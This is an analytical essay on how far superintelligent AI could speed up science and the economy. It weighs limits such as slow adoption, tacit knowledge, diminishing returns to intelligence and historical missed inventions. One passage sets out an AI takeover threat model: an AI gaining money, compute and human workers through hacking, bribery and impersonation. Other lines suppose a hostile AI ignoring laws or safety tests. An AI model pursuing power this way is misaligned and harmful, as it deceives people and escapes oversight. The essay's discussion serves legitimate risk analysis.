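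Testing can also miss failures that appear only in use. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A smarter designer would surely have caught this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that much of what an organization knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. They also think societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people to learn faster.

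Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended the view without changing it much. In May 2025 they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that no threshold of AI ability will produce sudden effects. A longer guide followed in September. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, it argues that people can get access to a tool instantly and still take a long time to work it into what they do. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (January 2026), a notice for a public conversation with Kapoor, still made the comparison with electricity and the internet.

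In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035, but objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects arrive gradually at first.

A more basic difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe advanced but controllable AI rather than a superintelligence. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they say they don't know what will come after the AI they describe. They also leave out military uses. Their evidence is about how quickly people change their habits. A superintelligence that ran its own company could build a new factory with the right layout, without retraining anyone. A criminal one could skip the safety tests. Slow adoption would therefore delay the benefits of a new technology for most people far more than it would limit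 what one well-equipped agent could do with it.

### Who keeps the machines running

An AI would need maintenance even if it could do without customers. Its computers run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and when a part fails, somebody has to replace it with one from a factory full of other people's machines.

This dependence is central to Timothy B. Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI. Lee (2023) sums up his view in the subtitle of *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*: "Software didn't eat the world and ...". The Realignment's podcast interview *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment* presents the 2010s as his evidence. Software changed the physical world much less in that decade than its enthusiasts expected, and he thinks it will be very hard for robots to take over the work that people do there.

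If Lee is right, an AI system that killed everyone soon would lose the people who maintain its hardware. That gives it a reason to wait, but people can keep a machine running without being in charge of it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail* makes this case even while assuming, in the sceptics' favour, that AI will never develop advanced nanotechnology, improve itself explosively or manipulate people better than the best con artist. An AI with great speed, perfect memory and superior planning could still use hacking, bribery and impersonation to get money and recruit people to work for it. How much it could do would depend heavily on its surroundings. The essay points out that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London might not manage much more. Today, however, anyone can rent computing power almost anonymously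 and hire workers without meeting them. Lee's argument that AI will need human labour for a long time is therefore good, but the argument that this need would keep it from gaining power is much weaker.

### What past trial and error can show

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nearly all of these examples record how many tests humans needed, which may be more than physics requires. When a laboratory spends months trying to machine an electrode and a banister rail would do, the delay isn't due to a physical limit on building lasers. Collins estimates that better cooperation between laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on those electrodes alone. The 20 years that Western physicists took over sapphire also include delays caused by the Cold War, mutual distrust and using the wrong grease.

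This reply defeats any argument that assumes a past project could not have gone faster. It works best against arguments from tacit knowledge and slow adoption, because those delays come largely from how people learn and organize themselves. It works less well against arguments from missing facts, and hardly at all when a coating takes 15 years to fail. It also doesn't show that a superintelligence would need only a few tests. If a human team ran a hundred, the smallest sufficient number might have been three or ninety, and we usually can't tell which from the project's history.

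Collins records one hint about what reduces the number of trials needed. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone at the time considered insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. His many earlier trials meant he needed fewer this time, and a superintelligence could draw on that experience only if somebody had recorded it.

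## The middle position: diminishing returns to intelligence

The Canadian scientist's experience with lasers saved him some trials, though not all of them. Most people in this debate would accept that intelligence also saves some trials, and they mainly disagree about how many. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests approaching this through the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots falls because hiring more of them doesn't help much. The marginal return to intelligence is how much faster or better a task gets done when the mind doing it becomes somewhat smarter.

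He asks this about his "country of geniuses", millions of copies of an AI system. Each is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. They have no bodies, but they can order materials, run laboratory robots and direct human technicians.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do. Two of them, the speed of the outside world and the need for data, roughly match Kelly's objections about slow cells and missing collider results.

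Intrinsic complexity is an obstacle that faster experiments don't remove. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting positions a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because 20 doublings multiply an error by about a million. Amodei concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can. It might still control such a system, since an agent that can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need to predict far ahead.

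The fourth factor is constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. These would slow an AI that behaved as its makers intended, but a hostile one might ignore them.

Physical laws are the only limits he treats as absolute. He expects intelligence to provide ways around the others over time. Biologists might learn to get the same answer from cells in a dish as from slower experiments on mice, and physicists can build a bigger accelerator. Intelligence would therefore be heavily limited at first and less so later.

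### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, a former biologist, guesses that powerful AI would speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that most progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as a new microscope or a method of editing genes. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and he takes this as a sign that skill matters more than long experiments. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because successful researchers also attract more money and better students. He adds that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them at the same time.

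His upper limit comes from delays rather than from a maximum rate of progress. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean at least 100 years of progress per year. His reason is that experiments and new hardware have an unavoidable delay and must go through some minimum number of rounds. If every project needed four rounds of six months, the geniuses would finish nothing in the first year, but they might finish a thousand projects together at the end of the second.

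Readers who expected faster change objected that in Amodei's scenario AI stops improving soon after it overtakes the best humans. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, where he says he thinks AI will probably build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence diminish. The critics don't see how he can be confident that the effect will be so limited. AI systems might give each bottleneck many times more thought than our whole civilization has given to any subject, and a single discovery, such as robots that run experiments ten times faster than technicians, could speed up many fields.

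The critics are right that his list doesn't prove a limit, but they haven't shown that every bottleneck can be avoided. For example, a faster technician would still have to wait for a mouse to grow old.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei kept the estimate in his 2026 essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) recalls his hopes for biology before turning to the dangers of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower AI development but still thought AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. He now counts those years from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, as he did in 2024.

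His account of the obstacles has changed more. In 2024 he allowed about a year for all the testing of a drug that works really well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European regulatory process. A cure that entered that process tomorrow would take up most of the decade in his estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on regulators changing their rules or making exceptions. He thinks AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow steps, such as testing for toxicity in several animal species. He also writes that AI's ability to build better AI may "supercharge" economic growth, which sounds bolder than his 2024 footnote.

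The same essay warns of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world". This is compatible with diminishing returns in medicine, because the returns depend on the task. Clinical trials limit how fast medicine can advance, but not how fast someone can use AI to spy on a population or command drones.

### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Amodei's limits all lie outside the mind. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI capabilities, suspects that intelligence also has a limit of its own. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which brings only marginal improvement once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks clever people are close to the bound but not at it. Machines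 will also be faster and have perfect memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

Some tasks have such a bound. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who guesses heads at random on 60% of throws will be right 52% of the time. Someone cleverer will always guess heads and be right 60% of the time, and a superintelligence with the same information can't beat that. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that forecasting elections is much like this, and that AI won't do meaningfully better at it than trained people.

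But the bound depends on the information available. A superintelligence that could film the coin leaving the thumb might do far better than 60%. The best humans may also be well below the bound, as they are in chess. Chollet may still be right about many kinds of reasoning, but his bound wouldn't limit how much data an AI collects or how many copies of it work at once.

Smith takes the bound seriously but still thinks AI might raise productivity enormously. He suggests on Noahpinion that companies could fit factories with sensors and give workers recording glasses. AI might then learn the tacit knowledge that lets a firm such as Zeiss make unusually good mirrors.

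He also proposes that nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress, while AI systems now use language fluently. If plasma or turbulent air has similar regularities, AI could do science that no group of humans could do with ordinary tools, and Chollet would be overestimating how much tools can make up for the limits of human intelligence. But language is a favourable case, because people had already written vast amounts of text for AI to learn from. Somebody would have to collect the equivalent data for plasma.

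Smith believes machines smarter than people already exist, and observes that daily life has hardly changed. Diminishing returns would explain this, but so would the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Jones's model of research

Neither Amodei nor Chollet offers a way to calculate the returns to intelligence. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does. He is not the Jones who wrote with Tonetti. He treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to one outcome, Z, which might be the efficiency of solar cells or how long people live with a heart condition. Z improves at the rate

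ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task and ζ is a constant that sets the scale. If φ is above zero, improving Z becomes easier as Z rises, and if φ is below zero it becomes harder. The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines how much a weak task holds back the rest. Jones assumes that it is below zero.

An example with two tasks shows what θ does. Suppose each task has an output of 1, and the output of one then becomes infinite. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which also becomes infinite. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which rises only to 2. If θ is far below zero, the result stays close to 1, because it depends almost entirely on the weaker task.

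In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a share γ of them. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. On a given task, a unit of machinery produces m and costs μ, while a unit of labour produces H and costs w. The laboratory uses a machine only where it produces at least as much as labour for the same money (m/μ ≥ H/w). It then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make Z improve as fast as possible.

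Jones combines the productivities of all the machine tasks into one average, M. If M becomes λ times larger, progress becomes η times faster, where

η = (1 − (1 − λ^−b)s)^(−1/b), and b = θ/(θ − 1).

The remaining symbol, s, is the share of the research budget spent on machines before the improvement. In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, pay is about two thirds of research spending, so Jones mostly uses s = 1/3. With θ = −1, b is 1/2. Machines 10 times better then make progress about 1.7 times faster, machines 100 times better make it about 2.0 times faster, and infinitely good machines make it 2.25 times faster. Even this overstates AI's effect, because spending on things other than pay includes buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite improvement makes progress 1.44 times faster.

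These ceilings are low because people keep doing everything they do now. Jones also calculates the ceilings if AI takes over human tasks. If the improved machines are infinitely good, the ceiling is R^(−1/b), where R is the share of today's spending that pays for the work they don't do, and b depends only on θ. When θ = −1, the ceiling is 1/R². Jones gives the ceilings of 1.44, 2.25, 4 and 225 in the table below, and the others follow from the same model.

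| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Today's spending on the rest (R) | Ceiling if θ = −1/2 | Ceiling if θ = −1 | Ceiling as θ falls without bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 83% | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 33% | 27 | 9 | 3 |
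| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 3,375 | 225 | 15 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 79 | 18 | 4.3 |

The figure of 225 holds only if every telescope and centrifuge becomes infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the ceiling drops to 18.

The last column contains the ceilings from the partial speed-up formula. As θ falls without bound, b approaches 1 and the equation for η becomes 1/(1 − s + s/λ), where s is now a share of money instead of time.

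The model allows Amodei's tenfold speed-up, but only if AI can do a wide range of tasks. With θ = −1, R has to fall below about 32%, which means AI would have to take over about 53% of human research tasks if all the machines became infinitely good, or about 78% if half of the machine tasks didn't improve. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

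A speed-up may also fade. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both economic growth and the improvement of computer chips, which means that percentage growth slows as Z rises unless research spending or AI keeps increasing. Slow progress in one field can also limit the benefits of faster progress in another. Someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease, so a tenfold speed-up in cancer research wouldn't make lives ten times longer.

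Smaller gains would still matter a great deal. Jones considers productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%. Over 150 years, the faster rate would multiply living standards by about 50 instead of about 15.

### What the model takes for granted

The choice of θ matters a lot when AI can do most tasks. In the table's row for 90% of human tasks, changing θ from −1/2 to −1 cuts the ceiling by a factor of 15. Jones takes −1 mainly from his 2019 research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of fields of science and technology. They estimated how the contributions of different people combine, and found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. This is real evidence of bottlenecks, but it comes from human colleagues, and AI might combine differently with people and equipment.

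His other evidence comes from tools that already far outperform people. A computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good argument against expecting much from a machine that excels at a single task, but it is weaker when the machine can do nearly every task.

The model also assumes that a laboratory can speed up a slow task by spending more on it. With θ = −1, infinitely good machines would make progress only 1.5 times faster if the laboratory left the rest of its spending unchanged. The speed-up reaches 2.25 because the laboratory moves the third of its budget that it no longer needs for machines into human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. But hiring more technicians doesn't make a coating corrode sooner. For work that consists mostly of such waits, the partial speed-up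 formula is a better guide, with s measured in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's examples suggest an error in the other direction. The model holds both θ and the list of tasks fixed, whereas they expect a superintelligence to change both. A thinker who finds an answer in old data no longer needs the experiment that would have supplied it, so the list gets shorter. The GPS designers prepared for either answer about relativity, which made their project less sensitive to one mistake. In Jones's terms, that is like raising θ.

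Jones can represent some of this in his model. If a simulation replaces an animal test, he can count the test as a task that AI has taken over. But he would need an estimate of how many tests simulations can replace, and the two sides already disagreed about that. The list of tasks can also grow, because, as Jones notes, new tools can create new tasks for people. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed important parts of particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the work.

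### Saturation across the economy

A working paper from the Brookings Institution applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers whatever workers can do remotely. Surgery counts as physical, even though it takes a lot of thought, because somebody has to be in the room. The two parts combine through the same kind of average that Jones uses. In the simplest case, with equal weights, output is

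((P^θ + I^θ)/2)^(1/θ).

With θ = −1, output can never exceed 2P, however large I becomes. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". For example, AI could write better teaching materials, but somebody must still teach the class. If θ is above zero, intelligence can replace physical production well enough that output has no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu argue that economists who expect mild effects can justify this by assuming that intelligence and physical production depend on each other, while AI experts who expect explosive growth can justify it by assuming that intelligence can replace physical production.

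The same assumption affects wages. In the main simulation, where the stock of AI stays fixed, automating more of the intelligence work first raises wages and then lowers them as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and eventually level off.

Their evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right. They borrow the crucial parameter from studies of how manufacturers substitute machines for workers, and some of their other values are only illustrative. They also cite findings that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and that the very highest earners score slightly lower on tests of ability than those just below them. But earnings also depend on luck and connections, and these findings cover only the human range of intelligence. Remote teaching during the pandemic damaged pupils' results, which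 is better evidence that physical presence matters, at least in schools.

The ceiling also holds only while physical production stays fixed. If AI designs and runs factories that make more robots, P grows and the ceiling rises. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might also turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise θ. Their model therefore shows that AI can't make the economy grow without limit by thinking alone, but it doesn't establish how fast AI could expand physical production.

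### What someone would have to measure

Jones proposes starting with one outcome, such as a new drug for a particular cancer, and listing every task needed to achieve it. Researchers would then measure how much AI and people each get done per dollar on each task. These measurements would give the share of tasks that AI can do and how good it is at them. To estimate θ, researchers would vary the effort put into some tasks and see how much the outcome changes.

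He cites a test called PaperBench as a model. Its designers divided the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded steps. The best AI system in their 2025 study could do 21% of the work. AI has improved a lot since then. The same method could work for a drug or a battery.

Most AI tests report the percentage of correct answers, which can be a misleading measure of engineering ability. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time scores 90%. But if a rocket takes ten such steps, each independent, and all must be right, the system will produce a working rocket only about 35% of the time.

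To settle the argument about physical iteration, researchers would also need to record how long each task takes, which tasks must wait for others, and how many rounds of testing a project goes through. They could then give comparable projects to weaker and stronger AI systems with the same laboratory and budget, and count the rounds. If stronger systems consistently needed fewer, Yudkowsky and Soares would have direct evidence that thinking can replace tests. Kelly would have the better case if the number hardly changed, at least up to the level of the best system in the study.

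## What history says about missed opportunities

Nobody has yet run that comparison. In the meantime, historians can study how often people left a workable and valuable idea unused, and for how long. They also need to find out why, because a smarter mind gains more where nobody had noticed the idea than where people knew about it but couldn't or wouldn't use it.

### Inventions that came late

For thousands of years, weavers passed the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the loom from one hand to the other. In 1733 John Kay of Lancashire put a wooden box at each side to catch the shuttle, and added a string and handle to jerk the shuttle across. This "flying shuttle" made weavers far more productive. Anton Howes argues in *Is Innovation in Human Nature* that nothing had prevented people from inventing it earlier. It took only wood and string, and wool had been England's main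 industry since the Middle Ages. Kay had no special incentive to invent it either. The device was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors copied it, and angry weavers drove him to France. Howes concludes that people often fail to improve things because it never occurs to them. At a conference where name tags kept flipping over, only one person out of hundreds thought to write their name on both sides.

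Kay had more relevant experience than this suggests. According to Grace's Guide, he had trained with a maker of loom parts, had improved one of those parts by about 1726, and patented a machine for twisting twine in 1730. He also spent heavily on defending his shuttle patent and recovered nothing from those who used it. An earlier weaver with the same idea might have kept quiet about it and left no record. If Howes is right, a mind that routinely tried to improve everything would find many such opportunities. It would find fewer if earlier weavers had thought of the shuttle but kept quiet because they expected only trouble from it.

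The bicycle is harder to explain. In 1817, Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. IEEE Spectrum reports that he covered nearly 16 kilometres in just over an hour, faster than a typical carriage. Pedals didn't catch on until the 1860s. Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, lists advances that people cite to explain the delay, such as hollow metal tubes, wire spokes and rubber tyres. He thinks a cheap, practical bicycle may have needed these, but that people could have experimented much earlier with wooden frames, metal rims and belts. But The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* notes Nick Szabo's point that bearings are important for reducing friction, and that even the first, mostly wooden prototype apparently had brass ones. There were also few hard roads. Someone who thought of the bicycle in 1700 could probably have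 built a poor one, and would then have had to wait for other industries to improve or work on improving them.

Inventors were patenting wheeled trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024), although people often say that nobody thought of putting wheels on luggage until after the Moon landing. In 1867 an artist named Louis Ransom patented a cylindrical trunk that rolled on metal hoops, but it never caught on. Demand grew when airports got bigger and porters scarcer, as Bernard Sadow explained in the patent application for his wheeled suitcase (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). But Sadow's suitcase was top-heavy and hard to turn. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the modern version, which has a long handle and wheels on the short side.

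In RNZ's *How good ideas are ignored in an economy built for men* (2021), the journalist Katrine Marçal blames ideas about gender for the slow adoption of wheeled suitcases, and Hagley's curator agrees that many people thought it manly to carry one's own bags. If they are right, a seller who took seriously the women who travelled alone might have made money sooner. But a superintelligence in 1900 would have gained little from the idea alone, because inventors already had it.

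All three examples became famous because they look like oversights. Brian Potter, a writer on industry, used the AI system Claude to estimate more systematically how much earlier people could have made a wide range of inventions. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes the results in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier. Aeroplanes needed a light, powerful engine. One existed by about 1880, so powered flight was feasible from the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers achieved it in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print that surgeons might use nitrous oxide, but surgical anaesthesia did not start to spread until 1846.

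Estimates of this kind can mistake what the real inventor used for what any inventor would have needed. The Roots of Progress, Crawford's site, sets a stricter standard for claiming that an invention had to wait. The standard requires strong demand, several earlier attempts, and a new component that made a large, measurable difference. The computer meets it, because armies wanted one, people had built slower machines, and a new technology made them about a thousand times faster. The flying shuttle hasn't been shown to meet it, because nobody has found a series of failed earlier attempts.

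Tabarrok finds Potter's results reassuring, since people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. But "soon" here can mean 15 years, much longer than Cotra's year or two. If ten important inventions became feasible every year and each was made 15 years later, 150 feasible inventions would still be unmade at any moment. A superintelligence could therefore find many inventions to make even if people never overlooked one for a century.

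### A treatment hidden in the library

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which blood stops flowing properly to their fingers and toes, usually in the cold. Swanson noticed that some papers reported that these patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too easily. Others reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less sticky and relaxed blood vessels. He searched the medical databases and found that the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. As far as he could tell, nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help.

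Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil and then put their hands in cold water. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the cold stopped causing attacks in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the oil did nothing and the same 6 patients would have improved anyway, chance would put at least 5 of them in the fish oil group about 12% of the time. Kremer had also been testing fish oil on arthritis before Swanson's paper came out, so doctors might have tried it on Raynaud's without his suggestion.

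Swanson looked for these links by hand. Ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, which is too many for a person to check but perhaps not for a fast AI that could read everything. Most of the links it found would be worthless, because two effects that look as though they should combine often don't. So reading can produce good guesses with little effort, but someone still has to choose which ones to test and find patients willing to take part in the tests, for example by putting their hands in cold water.

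### Discoveries made more than once

Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be surprising if ideas often went unnoticed for long. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases. He argued in 1961 that repeated discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because others working on them gave up when they heard the news. On this view, someone soon finds any idea once it becomes possible to discover.

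However, Merton didn't require the discoveries to be close together in time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists went without them for 34 years, until three botanists arrived at much the same results in 1900.

The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that Merton's numbers are compatible with a lot of missed ideas. Price imagined a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The share of apples that exactly k people reach for is about

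1 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718. So two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Merton had found 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. In Price's model, 368 apples are left hanging because nobody reaches for them.

Price's model shows that scientists can often make the same discovery independently even when there are others left to find. When some ideas are much more obvious than the rest, several people find those and may leave the rest alone. The model doesn't prove that scientists miss a third of what they could find, because Price chose equal numbers of people and apples, and real scientists know roughly where to look and can try again the next year.

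### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Another way to argue that few easy ideas remain is to measure how much work the next one takes. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). (This is the Jones who wrote with Tonetti.) They define research productivity as

growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers,

where they estimate the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States, research effort has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

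Some economists dispute what this measures. Suppose a group of researchers improves a technology by 10 units every year. That is 10% growth when the technology stands at 100 units, but 1% when it reaches 1,000. Bloom and his co-authors would say that research productivity had fallen tenfold, even though the group was still adding as much each year. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to grow by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. But if 23 times as many researchers add the same amount each year, each one adds much less.

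Alexey Guzey and other critics object to the figures for the whole economy because they use total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Regulation and shifts between industries can change it, as well as new ideas. This objection doesn't apply to the chip figures, which are based on transistor counts.

Falling productivity per researcher is good evidence that progress along established lines takes more and more work, but weaker evidence that people have used up the easy ideas in general. Some of the fall may come from crowding, since many teams now work on the same problems. The measure also misses inventions that nobody has thought to try, as was once true of the flying shuttle. A superintelligence working on chips would probably start where human engineers had got to, with the easiest improvements already made, but it could also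 look in areas where few people had worked.

### Why some openings last

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tries to predict where missed opportunities can be found. If everyone could see that a share selling for $100 today would be worth $120 next week, traders would buy it until the price was nearly $120. Competition quickly removes an opportunity like this because anyone who notices it can act on it and keep the profit.

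Competition fails if any of those conditions is missing. Someone who is sure the houses in a town are overpriced can decline to buy one, but has no simple way to make money when prices fall, so prices can stay wrong even when plenty of people know it. The people who make a decision may also not benefit from getting it right, or each person may be stuck because everyone else is. A young biologist might think a famous journal is a waste of money and still publish there, because universities hire people who do.

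Yudkowsky gives the example of babies who can't absorb food and must be fed through a vein. For years, the standard formula in the United States used soybean oil as its source of fat. Doctors had evidence that this formula damaged the liver and that a fish oil formula available in Europe was safer, but American regulators didn't approve the fish oil formula until 2018. A superintelligence that read the literature in 2010 would have learned what those doctors already knew, but most hospitals would still have been using soybean oil.

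Yudkowsky's other medical example turned out differently. His wife had winter depression that the usual light box didn't cure. He reasoned that much more light might work, found no study that had tried it, and hung about 130 bulbs in their home. Her depression seemed to lift, though this was only one patient, not a trial. Researchers had left this opportunity open because they had little to gain from studying it, but Yudkowsky had a reason to try it and didn't need anyone's permission.

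So bad incentives can leave an opening for a smarter agent, provided the agent has different goals from the people who ignored the opening and can act without them. Undiscovered software flaws may often fit this description. If using the opening depends on a regulator or on thousands of people changing their habits at once, the agent also needs authority, money, influence or a willingness to break rules, as Kay's competitors did when they copied his patented shuttle. A large group of AI copies with the same goals could avoid the young biologist's problem among themselves, because they could all switch journals on the same day.

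### Sudden jumps

If an unnoticed opportunity is big enough, the first person to use it should produce a sudden jump in some measure of technology. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI might progress suddenly. It collected around ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). It then studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, according to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

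They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Of the 63 events they found that caused jumps of ten years or more, only ten caused jumps that were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses what might have caused each one.

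| Event | What jumped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear, but taller pyramids soon followed |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Its designer, Brunel, wanted a giant ship |
| Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of short messages | Cables replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
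| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Planes were already fast and finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | A busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | A missile with that range has to be very fast |
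| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | A surprising new class of materials |

Few of these were opportunities that anyone could have taken much earlier just by being clever. Planes and rockets had been improving steadily, and broke the record once they could cross an ocean. People could perhaps have built something like the Paris Gun sooner, but it was a poor weapon, and the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds.

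The superconductors come closest to a missed opportunity. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. Most physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 degrees Celsius over absolute zero. In 1985 Claude Michel, Bernard Raveau and a colleague in France published measurements of a ceramic containing copper that conducted electricity well, but they didn't cool it below about −100°C. Georg Bednorz, a physicist at IBM in Zurich, read their paper, and in 1986 he and Alex Müller cooled a similar ceramic much further and found that it began to superconduct at around 30 degrees above absolute zero. Within two years other materials of this type had raised the record to about 125. The French chemists had needed only one colder measurement to make the discovery, which won Bednorz and Müller a Nobel Prize. A superintelligence might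 well have suggested that measurement, but it couldn't have been sure of the result until someone made it.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Grace asks whether trends jump more when people put less effort into improving them, but doesn't answer the question. If they do, a superintelligence should look for openings where people haven't tried hard to make improvements, though many of those improvements will be ones that people don't much want.

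### Ideas that no human has had

All of these samples consist of ideas that some human eventually had. Potter can't ask Claude how late an invention is if nobody has made it yet, and Merton couldn't count the discoverers of something undiscovered. The samples can give a rough minimum for how much a superintelligence would find. If people left anaesthesia unused for decades, a smarter mind in their place would probably have found at least that. The samples can't give a maximum, because they contain no ideas beyond human reach. Price's orchard model has the same limit, since how often people of similar ability make the same discovery doesn't show how many discoveries are beyond all of them.

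Even the minimum may be out of date, because there are far more researchers now than in Kay's time, and they can search in seconds a literature that Swanson had to work through by hand. Today's AI systems can search it too, and if Christiano is right, they will have taken many of the easiest opportunities before a superintelligence arrives. But the literature has also grown, and every new technology creates combinations that nobody has had time to try.

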